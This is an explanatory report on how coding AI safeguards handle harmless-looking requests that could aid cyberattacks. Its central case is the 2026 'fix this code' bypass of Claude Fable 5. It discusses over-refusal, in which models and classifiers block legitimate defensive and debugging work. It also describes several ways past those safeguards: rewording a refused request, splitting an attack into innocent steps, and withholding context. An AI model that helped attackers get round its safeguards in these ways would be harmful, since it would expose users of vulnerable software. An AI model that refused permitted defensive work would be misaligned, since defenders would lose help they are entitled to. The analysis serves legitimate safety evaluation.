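# Testing whether code-generating AI resists harmless-looking requests for dangerous help

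## Why can a harmless-looking coding request be a security problem?

Code-generation models are language models that people use to write, review or repair software. A programmer describes in plain English what a program should do, or pastes in faulty code, and the model replies with code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the usual tasks as including completing half-written code, translating it between programming languages, repairing it and generating it from a description. Some of these models are used through a chat window or a code editor. Others work as coding agents, which use tools to read a project's files, run programs, check the results and continue through many steps from a single instruction. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are agents that a developer starts from a terminal.

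A model that can fix software can also help someone break into it, so developers add safeguards against assisting cyberattacks. But much of what an attacker wants looks like ordinary programming work. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended a new model, Claude Fable 5, for all users after the US government placed export controls on it over a bypass of its safeguards. Fortune (2026), following the security specialist Katie Moussouris, summarized the bypass as "fix this code".

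### What a repair gives away

The US standards institute NIST defines a vulnerability roughly as a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. An exploit is code, or sometimes only a specially built input, that takes advantage of the weakness. A patch is a change to the program that fixes it.

Suppose a small shop's website contains this function, which shows customers their invoices:

```
show_invoice(number, customer):
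    return invoices[number]
```

It works. It also gives any customer any invoice, because nothing checks whose invoice it is. The shop's owner pastes the file into a chat window and asks for a repair, without mentioning security. To repair the file, the model first has to notice the missing check. The new version has one more line:

```
show_invoice(number, customer):
    if invoices[number].owner is not customer: refuse
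    return invoices[number]
```

The owner installs the corrected file and the problem is over. But anyone who compares the two versions can see where the flaw was and that a request for somebody else's invoice number triggers it. That knowledge is of little use if the shop wrote the file itself and has replaced its only copy. If the file belongs to a free package that ten thousand shops run, the sender might not own a shop at all, and has now learned of a flaw in the software all ten thousand use. The request and the answer are identical in both cases. The cases differ only in whose software it is and what the sender does next, which are facts outside the conversation. Security specialists call an ability like this dual use, meaning that it serves both defenders and attackers.

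Researchers who measure how well models repair vulnerabilities treat finding the flaw as part of the task. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gives a model code and requires it to return either a patch or a statement that none is needed, so the model must work out whether anything is wrong. Some runs add hints, such as the type of vulnerability, to test whether they help the model locate the flaw more accurately.

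The idea that a patch reveals the flaw it fixes is much older than language models. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues set it out formally in 2008 in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Given a program and its patched version, the attacker looks for an input on which the original behaves unsafely and the patched version behaves safely. Many vulnerabilities arise because a program accepts inputs it should reject, and programmers usually fix them by adding the missing check. The new check shows where the flaw is and what condition triggers it. Any input that fails the check is therefore a candidate exploit, which the attacker can test by running the old program on it. In the paper's worked example, a program does arithmetic on a 32-bit number and goes wrong for three of about 4.3 billion possible values. Random guessing would almost never find one of them, but the added check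 identifies exactly those three.

Brumley and colleagues generated exploits for five Microsoft programs this way, usually within a few minutes. Their method covered only flaws caused by a missing check, so it did not handle other kinds of fixes, such as a patch that only makes a memory buffer larger.

How much an attacker can learn from a patch also depends on the form it comes in. In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) gave a model agent only the compiled Ubuntu Linux packages from before and after an update, without source code or a security notice. The agent located the patched function in 10 of 20 security updates. In six of the failures, the software that compares the two versions missed the right function or ranked it too low, so the model never examined it.

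The results are stronger when models have the source code. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on "N-days", flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched. They gave the models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The models first had to write a proof of concept, here an input that crashes the old version but not the new one. Such a crash shows that the model has found the flaw and can trigger it on demand, but it does not give an attacker control. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced a crash for 14 of the 18 patches and went on to build 8 working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a crash for 11 patches and built only 2 exploits. For comparison, the WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after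 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

The drop from 11 to 2 matters when judging a repair request because a model can show exactly where a flaw is and still leave the sender far from an attack. Other reasons for caution about the figures are that Anthropic tested its own models, with the safeguards switched off on the public ones, and targeted only the JavaScript engine rather than the whole browser. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

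Timing adds to the problem. In *PoCEvolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 26,803 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities whose patches they could retrieve from GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the developers had committed the fix before the public announcement, with a median gap of 18 days. To some extent this is good practice, because a fix should be ready before a flaw is announced. But for a couple of weeks, a careful reader of the code can often learn about a flaw that most users have not heard of.

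All of this work concerns patches that maintainers had already made. A patch that a model writes on request may fix a flaw that nobody has reported, in which case only the person who asked for it has the patch. This case is probably more worrying, but only if that person could not have found the flaw with tools they already had.

### Three harms that tests often mix

People use "unsafe code" for at least three things. The first is writing malicious programs, such as ransomware or spyware, where the output itself is built to do harm. The second is finding or exploiting flaws in other people's software, where the output may be indistinguishable from a good security report. The third is giving insecure code to an honest user, such as a login page with a vulnerability, where nobody intends harm and the problem is the quality of the code.

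A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model that reliably refuses to write ransomware may still write an insecure login page, and one that writes very secure code may be better at finding vulnerabilities in other people's code as a result. A single safety score that combines the three is therefore hard to interpret.

Anthropic's published account of what Fable 5's classifiers should block separates malicious programs from attacks on software. Developing malware is "prohibited use", which the company wants blocked for everyone. Exploit development is "high-risk dual use" because professional testers do it every day with permission, and the company blocks it until it can better identify those professionals. Anthropic also aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but is less strict about finding others. It considers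 fixing simple or already known flaws benign. Insecure code written for an honest user appears in none of the categories, which makes sense because there is no misuse to block. The rest of this report covers malicious programs and attacks on other people's software, and discusses insecure code only where a test measures it.

### The safeguards and the ways past them

Developers combine several kinds of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as risky. A fallback sends a blocked request to a less capable model (Opus 4.8 in the case of Fable 5) instead of refusing it. Access limits reserve the riskiest abilities for users the developer knows. For example, Anthropic gave only a small group of partners access to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying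 model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Monitoring reviews past use for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this combination "defense in depth" and acknowledges that no single layer is perfect.

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. The difference is large in practice because an attack usually needs several kinds of help, and a narrow jailbreak may supply only one. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, a claim it had an obvious interest in making that week.

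Safeguards can also block harmless requests, errors known as false positives. Developers accept some of these on purpose by setting classifiers to stop some requests that are probably innocent. In cybersecurity, these errors hinder the people who are trying to protect systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security-sensitive terms, because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. The harm can be greater with coding agents, since an agent in the middle of a task may have nobody to ask what was meant.

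### Three kinds of harmless-looking request

A request can look harmless for quite different reasons, and a test that suits one may miss the others altogether.

A request can be honest, meaning what it appears to mean, and still have an answer that would help an attacker. The invoice repair is one example. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give another in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. A request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws could be routine defence or the first step of a break-in. They grade requests by how much of an attack the answer would carry out. Scanning the same code for syntax errors contributes nothing, and scanning it for security flaws contributes a little. Asking for working exploits as well is a meaningful contribution, and having the model find targets and attack them is nearly the whole attack.

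In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues that requests near the bottom of such a scale should not count as bypasses. She writes that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that no developer can remove this ability from a model without making it worse at defence. Her argument is strong for the repair but somewhat weaker for the test, because a test that properly confirms a security fix has to trigger the flaw in the old version, which makes it close to a proof-of-concept exploit.

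Counting refusals is an inadequate measure for honest requests, because a refusal is often the wrong answer. A useful test has to measure how much the answer adds to what an attacker could already do, and how many defenders the safeguard blocks. *CyberDualEval* (2026) takes a similar approach. It separates security analysis, proofs of concept and exploits, and counts excessive refusal as well as excessive help. It also scores each answer by how much it would reduce the effort still needed for actual misuse.

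A disguised request has a harmful aim but is worded like routine work. The sender is trying to get past the safeguard and will reword the request until something works. Linder and colleagues describe two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening remarks. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. This single pair shows that the weakness exists, but not how common it is. They argue that nobody can reliably deduce intent from the words of a request, so safeguards should judge its technical content and ignore its stated purpose. A test for this weakness keeps the technical task fixed, varies the wording around it and records how often the model switches between refusing and complying. It also needs people or programs that keep rewording the request after a refusal, so a fixed list of sincere questions from defenders is not enough.

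A split request spreads a harmful aim over many steps, each innocent when read alone. A user might ask about a network in one message, request a small script in another, and ask why the script fails in a third. A test that grades messages one at a time could judge every message harmless and miss the attack. Linder and colleagues admit that their framework has this gap, and they cite GTG-1002, an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a real case of small contributions adding up to a serious capability. A tester therefore has to run the whole sequence and grade what the sender has obtained by the end. A safeguard also has to consider messages together, perhaps across whole sessions. This is harder with coding agents, because their legitimate work also involves many small, unremarkable steps.

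## What happened when "fix this code" got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, took it offline on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July. The trouble started when Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's safeguards. Their report does not appear to be public, so outsiders know its contents only through people who have read it, chiefly Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who got her copy from Anthropic. The officials who called the finding dangerous mostly spoke anonymously and gave little technical detail.

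### From release to suspension and back

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models through its cloud service. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon researchers stress-testing Fable 5 in the days after its release found a bypass that, as they documented it, let users get information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models.

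Reports conflict about how the test came about. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source in Politico who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but it remained unclear whether Amazon ran the tests for that reason or on its own initiative. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised only broad concerns about frontier models. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, presents that report alongside a contrary account from an anonymous source. Amazon's statement to several news outlets neither confirmed nor described the test.

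The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). On the Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The export-control letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. and barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

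Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington, but talks on 15 June ended with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Moussouris describes the experiment in a post for Luta Security. The researchers collected open-source code with CVEs, which are publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and added new code with deliberately planted flaws. They gave this material to Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus and asked for a review of its security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and Fable 5 complied. Finally, they turned the output into scripts that test whether the patches work, which took several manual steps.

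If the code stayed the same and only the instruction changed, the switch from refusal to compliance almost certainly came from the wording. The chosen code suits this test because researchers who know where the flaws are can check whether a patch fixes them, and newly planted flaws can't have been described in any model's training data.

The same choice limits what the results show about attacks, because the more worrying case is an unreported flaw in software that people use. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that the paper discusses no such flaws.

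Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, but at least one other seems to have read it. Andrew Morris, the founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Amazon's report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs. GeekWire reports that he called the results "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". His view of the severity was much the same as Moussouris's, which matters because she is not wholly detached. Anthropic chose her as a reader and she was publicly campaigning against the controls, though she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

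The accounts differ more on what the model produced. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of 12 June, mentions only the discovery of "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Anthropic's 30 June post adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris describes scripts that test patches, which the researchers produced partly by hand. She also told the Washington Examiner that those scripts could be "turned into proof of concept code".

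These may all describe the same thing, since a proper test of a security patch is close to an exploit demonstration. But it makes some difference who wrote the code. If the researchers did the last steps by hand, they built the attack themselves from Fable 5's patch. If the model wrote the demonstration, it came close to the exploit development that Anthropic says it blocks for ordinary users.

"Previously known" is also incomplete if Moussouris is right that some of the flaws were planted. That is probably a harmless simplification, since a planted flaw threatens nobody. Omitting the exploit demonstration is harder to excuse, because it was the part of the finding most likely to worry a government. Anthropic may not have known all the details on the Friday evening. In the same statement, it complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it also said it had reviewed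 a report it believed was the basis for the order.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic mainly argued in its defence that Fable 5 had done nothing unusual. In the June 12 statement, it said that one named competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. By June 30, Anthropic had run a wider comparison and reported two results.

Anthropic wrote that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic tried could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's current model families, so its success suggests that the demonstration was quite easy to write.

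If these results are right, using the Amazon technique on this code gave a person nothing they could not have got from several other models without a bypass. This is a strong point in Anthropic's favour, and anyone with the report could check it using other companies' models, but hardly anyone has the report. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the list of flaws. It also did not say whether the weaker models had to find the exploitable flaw before demonstrating it or whether Anthropic pointed them to it, which would have made the task much easier.

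About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument, but Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories had not read the paper. They could vouch from experience that other models find bugs, but could not confirm that those models find these specific ones.

Even if Anthropic published everything, the comparison still could not show how far apart the models are, because all of them passed the test. Easy flaws were a sensible way to check whether a change of wording got past the safeguard, but they could not show whether the same wording would also draw out capabilities that only Fable 5 has. Anthropic writes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". The comparison supports this for the Amazon test, but leaves open whether the technique could have exposed such capabilities on harder code.

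### Was it a jailbreak?

The officials' case rested on the capabilities they thought the safeguard was blocking. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, made that case most fully in a post on X. According to the summary of his post in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it enables someone to operate a cyberweapon.

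FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes the strongest version of the claim, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that "opened the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. It does not quote any official using those words. Axios's sources described access to "portions" of Mythos. They also said the other companies had called officials with their concerns, which is not the same as finding a bypass.

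Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos stood out because it could find several vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself, potentially carrying out a whole attack. It was the first model to complete both test ranges that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses to measure hacking ability. Nothing that Moussouris, Morris or Anthropic describes comes close to these full abilities. The researchers got patches, the locations of some flaws, and one demonstration, which Haiku 4.5 could also write.

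The NSA may have seen more than Amazon did, or tried other techniques, but WIRED reports the agency's conclusion without its method. No public evidence supports the claim that the bypass gave access to the whole of Mythos, though nobody outside the government can rule it out.

Part of the disagreement may come from an ambiguity about what counts as reaching Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so in a sense a user reaches Mythos whenever Fable 5 answers a question that its safeguards should have stopped. Moussouris herself told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were "trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" so that the underlying Mythos model would find vulnerabilities. An official who heard that Amazon had reached Mythos would have heard something true in that sense, but it does not follow that Amazon had obtained the abilities for which Anthropic restricted Mythos.

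A better argument for the officials is that the safeguard failed, regardless of what the researchers obtained. thezvi, who thinks the suspension was absurd, illustrates this argument with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The escape is worrying even if the bear hurt nobody. The safeguard stopped a request for a security review but let through a request for a repair, and it might fail in the same way on code where the answer would be dangerous.

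thezvi accepts this reasoning for many AI failures but denies that anything went wrong in this one, and proposes an experiment that could settle it. Take real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Let someone who does not know where the flaw is attack that software with Fable 5 and the Amazon technique, and let others try with the two weaker models. If the first person gets further, the bypass provides an advantage.

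This is a good design because it replaces the easy flaws with ones that can reveal differences between the models, and it includes the work an attacker would have to do after receiving a patch. It would need careful handling, since it involves live flaws in software people depend on. Anthropic's post reports no result of this kind, so it is still unknown whether the technique could have unlocked a little or a lot.

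Fable 5 declined to look for security flaws in some code, but found and patched those flaws after the researchers reworded the request. Moussouris, who does not count such requests as bypasses, preferred the label "Defense Oriented Prompting", The Decoder reports. The requests may well have been proper for a defender to make, but her label is hard to accept as a description of what happened to the safeguard. Getting past a refusal by rewording the request fits the ordinary meaning of a bypass, even if the refusal was a mistake.

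The request also falls between two of the kinds described earlier. "Fix this code" is honest in that it asks for exactly what the sender receives. But these senders had already been refused and were looking for wording that would work, as people do when they disguise a request.

Anthropic takes a position in between. It accepts that there was a bypass but calls it a minor one that reached only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. This description fits the patches very well, since Anthropic's own policy treats fixes to simple or known flaws as benign. It fits the exploit demonstration less well. Anthropic says the demonstration was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, and the comparison supports that if one trusts it. Still, Anthropic sets its own safety margin and also judged what fell inside it, at a time when a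 milder verdict would help get its product back on sale.

The available evidence best supports calling this a narrow jailbreak with little demonstrated harm. Moussouris and Anthropic are both persuasive about the limited harm, but less persuasive when they suggest that the test established what the technique could do elsewhere.

### The repair and what 99% means

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic was willing to fix the bypass. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source who knew the administration's thinking said Anthropic's opening position was "this is not a real issue". A source close to the company denied any refusal. Another told FOX Business that the first call from officials included no details to act on, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

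Both accounts could be roughly right. Anthropic clearly kept the model up on the Friday until the formal order came and thought the finding was minor. But a company can think a finding is minor and still be willing to fix it once it knows what the complaint is.

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved safety classifier that targets the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

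Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", adding that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. If she meant that no one could stop the technique from working, she was wrong, at least by Anthropic's figure. But Anthropic concedes much of her point about defence. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is the work she said would suffer.

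A block rate alone isn't enough to judge the repair, because it counts only one kind of error. A classifier that stopped every request containing code would block the Amazon technique every time, but it would be useless to programmers. Anthropic's post doesn't report how many more honest requests the repair stops. It also doesn't describe the attempts behind the 99%, which could be close copies of the Amazon prompts or a wide range of rewordings. Blocking close copies would be much weaker evidence that the classifier can stop an attacker who keeps trying new phrases. The claim covers only "the specific technique described in the Amazon report".

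Anthropic says the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and reproduce the exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 declines for some other reason, someone who repeats the Amazon test today should get about the same help as before, so the repair seems to provide very little protection for the flaws in the report.

The classifier could matter much more for difficult flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot. It would deny attackers help in finding those flaws, so Moussouris goes too far in saying that a fix would *only* weaken defence. But it would deny the same help to a maintainer who pastes in a file and asks for a repair, and who may never learn that Fable 5 would have caught a flaw that Opus 4.8 missed. Moussouris would presumably reply that the benefit is temporary, since she expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 within months,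 while defenders lose that help from the first day.

The 99% figure shows that Anthropic can block this technique. It doesn't address Moussouris's main objection, which was about the downside of blocking it. The only public evidence on that is one sentence in which Anthropic admits there is a downside.

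## How do safeguards decide which coding requests to block?

The safety classifier that Anthropic improved during the suspension is part of a system with several stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical document released with the models, explains how the stages work together.

### What happens to a request

Suppose the shop owner with the faulty invoice function pastes it into the Claude app, chooses Fable 5 and asks for a repair. As Fable 5 processes the text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. A probe, a small detector trained to recognize certain patterns in those numbers, screens all traffic. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. They may also be harder to fool than a filter that looks for suspicious words, since two differently worded requests for the same thing can produce similar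 activations.

If the probe finds nothing suspicious, Fable 5 answers as usual. Otherwise the conversation goes to a second classifier, a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it. To train its cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and added attacks generated by its own automated red-teaming systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents because it thinks these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

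The result of a block depends on how the request was sent. In Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the owner. The Messages API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude, by default returns only a refusal with a category label giving the reason. The software's developer can retry with another model or opt in to automatic fallback. Moussouris describes Fable 5 as refusing Amazon's request for a security review rather than passing it to Opus 4.8. That may be because the researchers used the API, or because the model's own refusal training stopped the request.

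Telling users about a block helps honest people understand why they got a different model, but it also shows attackers which wording failed. Anthropic discussed this trade-off for another Fable 5 safeguard, which limits help with building rival AI models. It first ran that safeguard without notifying users, then apologized and made it visible. In the apology, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company wrote that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. The same reasoning presumably applies to the cyber safeguards, which were visible from the start.

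A block can also come well into a task. ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerable version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, along with the patch, and asks for a working exploit. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns. The delay suggests that the classifiers often reacted to the work as it developed, not just to the opening instruction. Anthropic reports in its launch post that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyber evaluations when the safeguards blocked requests outright, so the early turns in such tasks may be mostly preparation. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those launch evaluations.

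Because the classifiers fired consistently, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This is reasonable for tasks that resemble the tests, but a repair request that doesn't trigger the classifiers still gets the full model.

### The four categories

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the rules its cyber classifiers are meant to follow. They sort requests into four categories.

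| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; tampering with logs; sending stolen data to an attacker's device | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing an exploit; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
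| Benign use | Debugging; fixing simple or already identified flaws; responding to a security incident | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Requests fall into the prohibited category mainly because attackers gain much more from the answers than defenders do. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these requests also have defensive uses. For high-risk dual-use requests, only the person's identity and authorization distinguish a legitimate test from a break-in.

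The code involved often matters more than the type of task. Debugging ordinary software is benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. The task still matters, because taking malware apart to see how it works is benign. A classifier therefore has to examine both the code and the instruction.

The rules are stricter in practice than Anthropic had planned in the spring. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's plan to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual use in future general releases. The plan did not cover vulnerability detection, which was then in a separate dual-use category. Fable 5 also blocked much of what Anthropic now calls low-risk.

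The request "fix this code" does not fit neatly into these categories. Fixing a simple or already identified flaw is benign, so the invoice repair should be allowed. But a person who writes only "fix this code" has not identified a flaw, so the model must find it first, and finding flaws counts as dual use. The Amazon researchers knew where the flaws were, but by Moussouris's description, their request did not point them out to the model.

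The repaired classifier makes this more awkward, because the extra harmless requests it flags come from routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign. The two positions are formally consistent, since the list describes what Anthropic wants to allow and the company treats blocks of benign requests as errors it has chosen to tolerate, but those errors can still cut off a programmer's access to Fable 5 halfway through a repair.

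The line between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding is hard to apply because it depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. A classifier can't determine this from the request alone, since nobody yet knows what flaws a file contains or how hard they are to find when someone asks for a review. The classification also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. A classifier can estimate the difficulty from the type of software, or wait and examine the output, but in practice it has to allow or block most such requests together.

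### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier typically scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. No threshold avoids both errors unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

Anthropic sets a low threshold for blocking to create a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that only slightly misleads the classifier may unlock help that falls within the margin but isn't dangerous.

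When harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with low error rates can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the blocked requests are harmful.

This is because harmless requests are so much more common. If the developer caught the last harmful request by lowering the threshold until the classifier wrongly blocked 2% of harmless requests, it would block another 9,999 harmless requests to stop that one. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead spare about 9,000 harmless requests.

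In the example, the system blocks 101 harmless requests for every harmful one, so blocking is still worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than 101 times as much damage as a mistaken block. Helping an attacker break into a hospital would easily meet that test. Fallback also reduces the damage from a mistaken block, because the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. This makes a lower blocking threshold easier to justify, except for requests that involve difficult flaws Opus 4.8 would miss.

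Two stages make a low error rate easier to achieve. Suppose the probe sends all 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or 49,995, to the second classifier. That classifier then checks about 50,000 requests instead of a million, so the developer can use a larger and slower model for it. Even if it wrongly blocks one in five of the harmless requests it receives, that is only 9,999 requests. However, it cannot catch harmful requests that the probe misses, because it never receives them.

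Refusal training involves a similar trade-off. On cyber tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted.

### What the text cannot show

Better training can improve a classifier a great deal, but there is a limit to what it can learn from a request. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the limit precise:

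posterior odds of harm = prior odds of harm × likelihood ratio of the text

The prior odds are the number of harmful requests for each harmless one, before anyone looks at the text. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a harmful request contains this text, divided by the probability that a harmless request does. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds that a request with this text is harmful.

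In the invented example, the prior odds are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The same formula works if the evidence is the classifier's verdict. The classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio for a block is 99. The posterior odds are then 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, which matches the count above.

Now suppose attackers and defenders both send "fix this code" with the same file attached, and the message makes up the same share of each group's requests. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds are still 1 to 9,999. A better classifier can't change this by analyzing the message, because both groups' messages are identical. If the message made up a larger share of attackers' requests, the ratio would rise above 1 and the message would be somewhat more suspicious, but a classifier using only the text would still have to treat every copy alike.

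The limit matters much less for openly malicious requests. Few people have an honest reason to ask for ransomware, so the text alone gives a high ratio. The limit matters most for repair requests that look honest, where Linder and colleagues' warning about deducing intent from words fully applies.

Any further evidence has to come from outside the message, such as from the account, the rest of the session or the person's identity. Suppose that half of harmful requests, but only one in a thousand harmless ones, come from accounts with a particular suspicious history. That history has a likelihood ratio of 500, which would raise the odds of harm from 1:9,999 to about 1:20. If the message also triggered the classifier, and the two pieces of evidence were independent, the odds would rise to about 5:1, although neither signal alone would make harm more likely than not.

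Fable 5's classifiers already use some of this evidence, since they assess conversations and not only single messages. Claude Opus 5, a later model, uses the same two-stage design and applies it to everything the model reads. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, this includes memory, files, search results and connected tools, any of which can trigger a fallback. The extra context can reveal that an innocent-looking question is part of a harmful project, but it can also get an honest programmer blocked because of an old file they have never opened.

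An attacker can withhold the context, however. When Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, its red-teamers split some tasks into pieces that were defensive or educational on their own, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. The safeguards allowed the pieces, as Anthropic's policy says they should. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

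A developer can also limit users to a specific output, such as a patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that this carries much less risk than letting users steer the model directly. That is probably true, although a patch can still reveal the flaw it fixes.

### What the caution cost users

At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covers all the new classifiers, including those for biology and chemistry, so the share for cybersecurity alone cannot be higher. It also counts every intervention, whether or not the request was harmless, so it is not a false-positive rate.

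An average over all users is a poor measure of how often the classifiers interrupt the people most likely to be affected. If security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every security session, the overall figure could still be below 5%. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that in his initial tests Fable 5 passed his routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as benign. One person's early tests can't establish a rate, but they are consistent with the launch post, which describes classifiers that respond to requests "related to cybersecurity", a much broader category than attacks.

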